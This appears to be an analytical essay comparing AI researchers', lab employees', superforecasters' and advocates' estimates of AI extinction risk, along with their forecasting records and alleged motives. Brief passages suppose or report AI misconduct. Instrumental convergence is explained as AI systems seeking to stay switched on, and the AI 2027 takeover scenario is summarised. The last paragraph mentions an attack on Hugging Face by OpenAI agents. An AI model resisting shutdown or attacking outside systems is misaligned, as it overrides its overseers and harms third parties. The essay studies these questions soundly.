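*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a University College London survey that included no forecasts. The team invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to a public archive in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. Of these respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations and the rest worked in industry or the public sector. The team sorted 3,718 written answers to one question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", into 51 categories.

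Existential risk came sixteenth, with 3.4% of answers. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse with 9.9% and misinformation with 8.8%. There were too many categories for any to be very large, and O'Donovan and colleagues defined existential risk narrowly. They had separate categories for worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety problems (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives 12%, or slightly less if some answers fell into two categories. Either figure is defensible, depending on whether "existential risk" means only the final catastrophe or also the failures that might lead to it.

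In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a popular article about the survey, Karanam concluded that they are not. But a person's main worry does not show how likely they think other outcomes are. Suppose a researcher gives a 5% chance to extinction and a 90% chance to a large rise in AI-assisted fraud. If asked for one worry, this researcher might well choose fraud, and would then count as unconcerned in this survey but exactly typical in the other. Someone who puts extinction at 0.5% could still name it as their main worry because it would be so much worse than anything else.

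The AI Impacts data show the same pattern. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved, the spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The same sample gave a median probability of 5% to extinction or a similar outcome. The two surveys are therefore compatible. Someone aggregating forecasts needs the probability, but a legislator setting priorities may learn more from the concern ratings.

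O'Donovan and colleagues tested whether experts' views differed by employer, which they expected because universities, firms and public bodies give people different incentives. Firm employees agreed more often than others that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. They were also more likely to name hype (7% against 4%) or jobs (9% against 7%) as their main worry, and almost none named the environment. Similar proportions in every sector thought that most people do not understand the potential risks. On copyright, 47% of academics and 43% of industry researchers wanted companies to get explicit permission before training a model on someone's work.

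The survey does not report a difference between sectors in worry about existential risk, but a difference would have to be fairly large to show. Firms supplied at most about 855 of the written answers, which assumes that everyone outside universities and research organisations worked for a firm. Even with that many, a gap of less than about 1.4 percentage points would not have been statistically significant. The differences that did appear do not all favour the employer. Firm employees who think the public is too worried might be defending their industry, but firm employees also complained more about hype, which fits poorly with the theory that company staff talk AI up. An aggregator could not correct for both differences with a single adjustment.

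Respondents' beliefs about the technology mattered more than where they worked. Among people who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Hype was the main worry of 2% of the first group and 10% of the second.

### What each team says about the other

O'Donovan and colleagues object that the AI Impacts survey treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They argue that asking for the probability of extinction hides people's uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

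The complaint about forecasting has some merit. Grace and colleagues themselves warn that AI experts are not forecasting experts. They also found that respondents expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047 but every occupation only by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. The complaint about other kinds of risk is weaker, since the survey included questions about misinformation, inequality and authoritarian control.

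Grace's criticism of the London survey is mostly about who answered. AI Impacts puts that survey's response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for its own 2023 survey, and adds that O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran the London survey, report no effort to reduce or measure bias from people who did not reply. They paid no participants and left about a fifth of the completed surveys out of their analysis. They give a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. Counted the same way, the AI Impacts rate would be about 18%, so the gap is large on either definition. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people interested in such questions were more likely to take part.

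Survey organisers have affiliations too. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both fund work on AI risk, paid for the AI Impacts survey. Grace answers that such funding is easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. There is also some evidence on whether the organisers' names attracted sympathisers. In 2022 Grace sent some invitations with no logo and others under different logos, including those of the University of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI. Response rates before reminders were all 8 or 9%. Grace admits that this was not a careful experiment, because other parts of the invitation also changed.

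Both teams published their questions and methods, so a critic of either one can recalculate a response rate or regroup the categories.

### Differences within sectors and between them

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel, known as LEAP, that the Forecasting Research Institute designed to compare different kinds of expert. Each month its members give numerical forecasts of AI's abilities, adoption and effects. The 339 experts include people from industry, academic computer science, economics and policy, and the institute found only small differences between these groups.

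Individual panellists disagree far more. The most optimistic quarter expect AI-discovered drugs to make up 50% of sales of newly approved drugs in the United States in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expect 10%, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Knowing that a panellist works in industry would therefore do little to help predict that panellist's forecast. The outliers are the leaders of frontier labs, who have predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, earlier than the typical panellist. They are few and speak publicly for their companies, so their earlier forecasts do not show what their employees believe.

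LEAP also shows how survey figures can be misread. Its report originally gave a 23% chance that AI would make "rapid" progress by 2030. But the question had asked members to predict what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario was the closest match, as a discussion of the error in *Introducing LEAP* explains. Someone certain that 23% of the panel would choose it could answer 23% while thinking that rapid progress had almost no chance. The institute corrected the report after a reader objected.

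A Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts found them more optimistic about AI than the public but equally keen on more regulation, according to a summary by O'Donovan and colleagues. So an expert's optimism about AI does not show that they trust AI companies to regulate themselves.

The clearest sign of a split between labs and universities comes from Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta and others from universities such as Berkeley and Princeton. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical than lab researchers that it would lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities. The two groups disagreed about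 the speed of progress, as do the lab leaders and LEAP. With only 25 interviewees, choosing a few different people could have changed the result.

Inside information and incentives could each explain the lab researchers' higher expectations, but academics have their own reasons for caution. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), written by an academic, traces this caution to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation because researchers had promised too much. Academics responded by stressing rigorous results and avoiding predictions. If that habit lowers their forecasts, it is as much an incentive effect as a lab employee's optimism would be, and should be treated the same way.

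### Groups selected for concern

The differences between sectors look small compared with the gap between AI researchers in general and people who attend events about AI risk. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential security asked the AI safety leaders and thinkers there for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. 59 of them agreed to share their answers publicly, and the median was 25%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard University event gave an even higher median answer, between 40 and 60%, before the event began.

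| Group | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey (undated question) | 5% | 16.2% |
| Attendees at the existential-security summit | 25% | 34% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | 40–60% | 50.5% |

The size of the gap depends on whether medians or means are compared. The median odds of catastrophe given at the summit were about six times those given by the AI researchers, and the Harvard audience's were about 19 times as high, taking the middle of its range. The ratios between the means are smaller, about 2.7 and 5.3, because a minority of the AI researchers gave very high answers. Even these ratios are larger than the effect of wording in the AI Impacts survey, where a change in wording roughly doubled the median odds.

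Neither group is a representative sample, because people choose to attend an event about AI risk and organisers choose whom to invite to a summit. The Harvard study lists other possible causes of the gap, including a change to the question, answer ranges in place of exact numbers, and more than two years of rapid progress in AI. The effect of the time between surveys is hard to assess. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which AI researchers expected a 50% chance of human-level AI moved 13 years closer, yet their median probability of extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5%, as it had since 2016. Opinion may have moved more since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, 35% told AI Impacts, in answer to a different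 question, that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise, AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.38%.

One possible explanation is familiarity with the arguments. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, and 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas like this. Learning the arguments may have made experts worry, or experts who were already worried may have sought them out. The result fits both readings of selection equally,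 so an aggregator cannot use it to decide whether the summit's 25% deserves more weight or less.

For anyone combining expert judgments, the community the experts come from matters much more than the sector they work in. A panel of AI researchers would probably give a similar median whether most members came from industry or academia, as far as these surveys can detect. Replacing half of them with people from the summit would change the median a great deal. Recording only each expert's type of employer would put worried and unworried professors in the same category.

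### The missing lab employees

"Industry" in these surveys can mean a bank, a car manufacturer or a small software company, and only a few industry respondents work at the labs at the centre of the dispute. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is unusual in counting lab employees separately. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see a summary of the group's views between rounds. Of the 227 participants whose type of organisation it recorded, 102 worked at universities and nine, or 4%, at frontier AI companies.

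Nine lab employees are too few to show what a workforce of thousands believes. Even if the nine were drawn at random and their typical estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 5%, the typical estimate among all lab staff could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 12%, assuming that individuals vary as much as in the earlier calculation. Real samples are less representative than random ones, because lab employees who agree to join a study of AI risk are probably more interested in the subject than most of their colleagues.

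Far more lab employees have signed public statements. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) carries the signatures of 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They warn of a real risk that AI's abilities will outrun people's capacity to understand or control them, and ask the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing development. This shows that concern extends well beyond a few people who resigned. But employees chose whether to sign, and those who didn't may have disagreed, feared their managers or never seen the statement. The signatories also gave no probabilities, so some may put the risk at 2% and others at 50%.

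None of the surveys gives a probability of extinction from a random sample of frontier lab employees. Hubinger's and Nanda's estimates of 10% or more could be typical among their colleagues or several times higher than most, and anyone combining expert estimates has no measured difference to use to correct for lab employment.

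## How accurate forecasts from each group have been

The most direct way to test a discount is to compare each group's past forecasts with what happened, because surveys can show that two groups disagree but not which one was wrong. If lab employees' predictions about AI had usually come true a year late, an aggregator could add a year to the next one without working out whether pay, colleagues or temperament had caused the error. The direction and size of the correction would then come from the record, whereas in the worked panel they were assumptions.

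No group will ever have a track record on forecasts of human extinction. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Survival would be only weak evidence that the superforecasters were more accurate, because they gave it a probability just 1.03 times as high as the experts did (99.62% against 97%). After an extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Researchers can score forecasts of how fast AI improves, how much money it earns and, in only a few cases so far, how dangerous it has become. Most of the available scores compare experts with superforecasters or the public, and few compare lab staff with academics.

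### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants forecast first alone, then in groups of their own type. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged groups debated and forecast again. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the incentives rewarded both accuracy and written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. For questions that would not be settled for decades, participants could earn money by predicting each other's answers.

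Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The eightfold gap between the two groups' forecasts of extinction by 2100 remained after the debate, and the gap for 2030 was about 200-fold (0.02% against 0.0001%). Some participants later blamed comment threads that were poorly suited to the subject, and fatigue, since the groups met only after months of work. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

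Of the experts, 42% had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some of the gap between the two groups may therefore come from selection, as with the summit attendees who gave a median of 25%.

The Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had settled by mid-2025. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that the most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. The difference was not statistically significant. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved on a typical individual by about one standard deviation, so pooling everyone helped over five times as much as picking the best group would have. Individuals did not beat two simple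 algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.

The groups did differ on AI. Both underestimated progress on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Experts had given the four results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. Multiplying each group's four probabilities makes the combined results about 65 times more likely under the experts' forecasts than under the superforecasters'. This assumes the four results were independent, but one broad advance in language models probably drove them all. If they count as a single test, the ratio is closer to three.

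Experts were further off than superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air also fell far short of both groups' forecasts, and the experts had again expected more. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about new technology in both fields, but this made their forecasts more accurate only on AI. Discounting the experts' optimism because of the climate results would therefore have made the combined AI forecasts less accurate.

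The institute also tested whether short-run accuracy was correlated with beliefs about long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the better forecasters were neither more nor less worried about extinction. Thirty-eight questions measure a person's skill only roughly, so a weak link would not show up, but a strong one should have. An aggregator therefore cannot use these scores to choose between 3% and 0.38%.

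### Company leaders, experts and superforecasters since 2025

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of later progress. It includes company leaders, whom the tournament did not treat as a group. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July. AI experts also underestimated progress, though by less, while company leaders mostly expected it to be a little faster than it was.

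Todd suggests a rule of thumb that whatever company leaders say will happen in six months will happen in six to 18 months. This discount, estimated from experience, multiplies the waiting time by one to three. It widens the forecast's range and can only move the forecast later. It applies only to forecasts of capabilities.

*Introducing LEAP* reports that in January 2025 Dario Amodei predicted systems better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Treating this as a two-year forecast and stretching it by Todd's rule gives a date between January 2027 and January 2031. The rule may not hold over such a long period, since Todd states it for claims about the next six months. But even January 2031 is 19 years earlier than 2050, the median expert's date for a similar milestone in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.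 Lab leaders' forecasts, discounted by this rule, therefore still imply much faster progress than the typical expert expects.

Todd derived the rule after seeing the outcomes, so it has not yet been tested on new forecasts. The outcomes are also closely related, because most of the questions concern benchmark scores, revenue or mathematics, which all depend on whether the faster trend that began in 2024 continued. The earlier formula for correlated experts also applies to questions, and with a correlation of 0.5, ten questions are worth fewer than two independent ones. If progress had been slow, the most bullish group would probably have come last.

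Other periods give different rankings. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared AI researchers' 2016 predictions for 32 milestones with what had happened by early 2023 and judged them about right overall. Yet language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI's future. Superforecasters may already have corrected their error. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, they raised their estimate of AI's impact by about twice as much as experts did, and they now expect human-level AI slightly earlier than experts do. An aggregator who adjusts their forecasts toward faster progress because of the 2022 results could now overshoot.

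A forecaster's record also depends on the scoring method. AI Forecast Ledger's anonymous website, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and judged only one correct. The four misses included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code. The site picks the most publicized predictions and holds them to their deadlines, so one that comes true three months late is a miss. Under Todd's rule, it would be nearly right. The length of the delay is more useful than the number of misses to someone deciding when to have safeguards ready.

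Some predictions are too vague for either method. In 2023 Amodei said that within two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated human, even after an hour's conversation. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* quotes the remark. Whether the prediction came true on time depends on who was talking to the model and about what.

Todd has affiliations too. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on AI risk, and he sits on the LEAP panel, whose questions supply many of the forecasts he scores. His article also defends an essay he published in March 2025, which critics accused of repeating chief executives' hype. Fast progress makes both the essay and the career advice look better. Anyone can check the benchmark scores and revenue figures, so his interests matter mainly because they may have influenced which forecasts he selected. He includes some embarrassing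 forecasts of his own. For example, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

### Forecasters who warn of catastrophe

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI systems take over programming and then advance to superintelligence within a single year. The scenario warns that this could end in disaster, so critics who suspect advocates of exaggeration would expect its predictions to run far ahead of events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario by estimating how fast each measurable quantity had moved compared with its predictions. They found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%.

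At those rates, something the scenario placed 12 months away would take 16 to 18 months. That delay is well within the range of Todd's rule for company leaders, who are supposed to have the opposite bias if they play down the danger. The advocates' and chief executives' forecasts need roughly the same correction on timing, so these records don't support moving only one group's dates later when combining them.

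Authors who grade their own forecasts can choose a flattering method, but Lifland and Kokotajlo used the lower figure of 65%. Averaging over individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which they thought a worse indicator. They also report that progress on the length of coding tasks AI can complete was 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, depending on which curve counts as the prediction, because the graph they first published contained an error. Todd points out that the scenario described its authors' most likely future, which came earlier than their median forecast. The 65% therefore overstates how far off their overall expectations were.

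Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, worked with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, which ran the survey, to examine a larger sample of worried forecasters. The 421 participants had predicted what would happen in 2025. Three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, while the median estimate among AI researchers was 5%.

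| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = human experts' score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
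| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters overestimated AI performance on one benchmark, underestimated it on two and were almost exactly right on the others, so they did not generally exaggerate what AI would be able to do. They most clearly overestimated how many other people would share their concern. Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later.

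Some participants predicted lower cybersecurity scores because they expected labs to avoid publishing high ones, which would attract scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks this discount was one of the two main reasons they underestimated the Cybench score by 20 points. It was reasonable to suspect that labs would withhold high scores, but the participants had no measurement of how large the effect was and adjusted too much for it.

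One set of questions was more directly about danger. OpenAI rates how much its models could contribute to several kinds of catastrophe, and participants estimated the chance that each rating would rise. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and only 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. Although the group was selected for concern about AI, it had not been concerned enough about one of the most serious dangers. However, the ratings are a lab's own judgment of its models, and a rating can rise without anyone coming to harm.

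### A Millennium Prize Problem, years ahead of schedule

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous math problems, each with a $1 million prize. In August and September 2025, LEAP's panel of experts from several sectors estimated when AI would solve one or substantially help solve one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd reports that AI solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026.

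The 60% forecast favored the right outcome, since the event happened before 2040, but a straight line between the 2030 and 2040 figures puts the experts' even-odds date around 2038, nearly 12 years too late. The 10% forecast for 2027 is the fairer test. One event cannot refute a 10% forecast, but someone who had said 50% would have given the actual result five times the probability, and Todd, who had said 7%, gave it slightly less.

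Part of the error may come from the question's wording. The prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, and many of the forecasters who gave low probabilities took this to rule out 2027 and probably 2030, so their forecasts depended on a committee's timetable as well as on a mathematical result.

Knowing where the experts worked would not have helped, because computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry gave similar answers, as did superforecasters and the public. About a quarter of the panel's industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so this sample includes more people with inside knowledge than most do. Answers varied much more within each group than between groups. The top quarter of experts gave at least 50% by 2030, and the bottom quarter gave 10% or less.

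In January 2025, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, perhaps within a year or a year and a half. The problem was later revealed to be Navier–Stokes. In their written reasons, panellists with high forecasts often cited his statement as strong evidence, while those with low forecasts mostly left it out or dismissed what companies say about themselves. One expert quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems.

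The solution came 20 months after Hassabis spoke, though from OpenAI. Todd's rule would have turned the prediction into a range of 12 to 54 months, which includes the actual time. Giving the statement no weight made forecasts worse. This is only one case, and someone who trusted Musk's prediction for 2025 in the same way would have been badly wrong. The two cases favour stretching the timelines in such claims over believing or ignoring them.

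### From accuracy about pace to accuracy about danger

Some people think forecasters' records on AI capabilities should also be used to judge whom to trust about risk. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) describes attending a conference in 2015 and writing a sceptical article about its focus on AI. He now says he was wrong to dismiss the subject and puts much more trust in the people who predicted both transformative AI and its dangers. He works for a large funder of AI safety, so the conclusion suits his employer, though he reaches it by admitting a public error.

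People who foresaw the technology when most institutions ignored it may reason well about unfamiliar subjects, which should raise confidence in their other views. But Matthews notes that they disagree about the dangers, so their shared success cannot show which of them is right. He also mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists whose speculation was often badly wrong. Looking only at the futurists who turned out to be right makes futurists seem more reliable than they are.

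An expert's record of forecasting AI capabilities also gives only limited evidence about the accuracy of their risk estimates. Suppose two experts make the same forecast for every benchmark, and both give a 60% chance that developers will build superintelligence within a decade. One thinks it would then carry a 30% risk of extinction and the other thinks 1%, so their overall estimates are 18% and 0.6%. If rapid progress persuades both to raise the 60% to 90%, the estimates become 27% and 0.9%, and the first is still 30 times the second. Benchmark results can't show which expert's estimate of extinction risk is more accurate.

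The tournament gives a rough idea of how much of the disagreement is about the pace of AI progress. When superforecasters assumed that very advanced AI would arrive by 2070, their estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.38% to at least 1.5%, about half the experts' 3%. Experts would presumably have given more than 3% on the same assumption, so the two groups seem to disagree about the danger as well. Superforecasters' underestimation of AI progress is therefore a reason to raise their extinction estimate somewhat, but not to replace it with the experts'.

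A correct benchmark forecast may provide little evidence about the events that are supposed to lead to catastrophe. Many scenarios depend on AI speeding up AI research. In METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters agreed in advance that they would learn little about this speedup from AI beating humans on RE-Bench, because many already expected that result. They thought success at month-long research projects would be more informative. The worried forecasters in Epoch AI's sample were almost exactly right about RE-Bench, but by this standard their success is weak evidence for the rest of their worldview.

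Forecasts of smaller disasters would be a better test than forecasts of extinction, because people would survive to score them. In May and June 2026, LEAP members estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median of 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. In 2022, superforecasters had given a lower estimate of extinction risk than experts. A single upward correction for superforecasters' supposed complacency would therefore also raise their estimate for smaller disasters, which is already higher than the experts'.

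## Accusations of motive, and experts who changed employers

Forecasting records cannot show whose estimate of the danger is right, so people in the dispute often argue about each other's motives. Every group has reasons to push an estimate either up or down. Lab staff own equity, need to attract colleagues and customers, and want to believe their work does good. Advocates depend on donations and attention, and many have built friendships and an identity around the cause. Academics compete for grants, sometimes take company money, and can damage their reputations with a prediction that looks foolish.

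| Group | Interests that favour a higher estimate | Interests that favour a lower estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lab staff | Making the product sound powerful; winning rules that smaller rivals cannot afford; protecting a safety team's budget | Protecting the share price; recruiting; avoiding strict regulation; feeling that the work is good |
| Advocates | Raising money; getting press coverage; keeping the respect of worried colleagues | Looking moderate to officials; staying on good terms with friends at the labs |
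| Academics | Winning grants to study the danger; criticising a richer rival | Keeping company funding; avoiding ridicule; defending a field they helped to build |

A list of interests like this doesn't show which way a person is biased overall, because nobody knows how strongly each interest affects that person. For example, a researcher on a lab's safety team may have a budget that grows with public alarm and shares that would lose value because of it.

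### Critics who disagree about the direction

People who accuse labs of exaggerating risk often also allege *regulatory capture*, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. According to Fortune (2025), Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and others hold that Dario Amodei thinks only he can build AI safely and so wants to control the industry. Amodei called this an "outrageous lie". Huang has an interest too, since Nvidia sells more chips when more companies are building AI.

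Rules can favour large companies because much of the cost of complying is fixed. If safety tests cost $50 million a year, they would take 0.1% of the revenue of a lab that earns $50 billion and half the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. But a lab that wanted to profit this way would need officials to believe that it can handle AI safely and most others cannot. Evan Hubinger gave officials a reason to doubt Anthropic's safety in September 2026, when he wrote in a post that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Many people still read the post as fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, as Axios noted.

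Other critics accuse the same people of saying too little. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, complains in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei strikes down anyone who speaks too plainly. He was replying to an essay in which Amodei warned of serious risks. Amodei has made a similar complaint about the rest of his industry, telling Axios in 2025 that AI companies and the government should stop "sugar-coating" the job losses to come. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, objects to companies' explanation of why they can't stop. He told Reuters, in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post, that they exaggerate how much the race is a coordination problem, and that anyone doing something very dangerous should just slow down.

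Advocates also face both charges. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that some of the least sensible voices rose to the top in 2023 and 2024, often through sensational social media accounts, and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist, had the opposite worry, that effective altruists' ties to AI companies had made them too gentle. In a comment on Akash (2023), *[Linkpost] Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, he urged them to set aside their "all-too-close ties to the AI industry" and treat the companies themselves as the danger.

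Academics have been accused of understating AI risk since at least 2013, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) discussed its strategy with outsiders. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, said that academics mainly lacked "cause neutrality", the willingness to choose a problem by its importance. Eliezer Yudkowsky saw almost no attempts to study how to make advanced AI safe, according to MIRI's summary (2014). Alvin Goldman raised the opposite charge about research communities in general, that they may exaggerate their findings to attract funding. Some disputes with academics are more personal. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Scott Alexander calls the Harvard psychologist's public writing on the subject dishonourable, while Pinker says he has mostly offered reasonable arguments that AI may not be so dangerous.

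People also use funding and timing to argue that a whole campaign is insincere. According to Ough, Parker Thayer found that accounts of people worried about extinction amplified Jacob Coxon's resignation posts within minutes, shortly before the release of a radical AI bill. This is weak evidence of a plan, since people who already care about a subject tend to share news about it first. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) found a similar pattern among the critics. He collected more than 10,000 tweets and sorted them into nine lines of attack, each of which spiked just after Coxon resigned. Much of the activity came from accounts tied to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House. Johnston chose accounts because they promoted the backlash, so his sample cannot show what share of all sceptics have such ties. He also names several sceptics who have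 none that he knows of.

### Alexander's case that the warnings are not a plot

Alexander thinks the theories about corporate motives are all clearly false, because experts with no ties to big AI companies are just as concerned, the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and the supposed plots would be very stupid business. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, says Alexander supports a global pause in AI development. A pause is easier to win if the public believes the labs, so Alexander has a view of his own to defend.

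He supports the first reason with AI Impacts' 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. The survey has no matching sample of frontier lab staff, so it can't show that they and other researchers are equally worried. The choice of experts also matters, since the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had no obvious reason to please the labs and were much less worried. The survey does support the weaker claim that many people without a lab salary are worried, which is enough to refute the idea that the labs invented the fear.

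Alexander also mentions the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning. He says that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, although he has just explained that Hinton quit a job at Google in 2023. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and is not worried. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), LeCun calls every estimate a wild guess and says the danger is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. If warnings were good advertising, LeCun would have a reason to give them. But people who think company founders play the danger down would expect him to be calm.

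The second reason rests on personal histories, and Alexander describes Amodei's at most length. In October 2013 Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford and took part in the MIRI discussion, so he was thinking about the risk before he had a company to protect. Yet he was more sceptical than he is now. Yudkowsky described an AI that learns to make people happy by making them smile, and ends up filling the universe with smiley faces. Amodei found this kind of failure implausible. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), he suggests that a large fraction of potentially world-ending AIs might first make mistakes about the world that left them harmless.

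Amodei's account doesn't quite match Alexander's either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he joined the field in 2014 to speed up medical research and came to understand the risks soon afterwards. By 2017, when he worked at OpenAI, he was worried that companies would race each other and neglect safety. His concern therefore predates Anthropic, but Alexander's phrase "the exact same warnings" is an overstatement.

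Another of Amodei's views predates the job that might seem to explain it. He told jefftk (2017), in *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, that the most valuable safety research is also useful for present-day problems. That belief is convenient for someone at an AI company, because it means that safety work need not compete with building products. But he had already suggested in 2013 that there might be some correlation between an AI being safe and an AI working at all.

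Amodei's view on speed did change while he ran a company. In September 2026, a year after giving his 25% estimate in Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He says AI's growing role in building its successors and the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face persuaded him. A critic could answer that a slowdown suits a company near the front, and Amodei does say that frontier developers need not lose their commercial advantage in a coordinated one. He also committed Anthropic, whatever its rivals do, to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.

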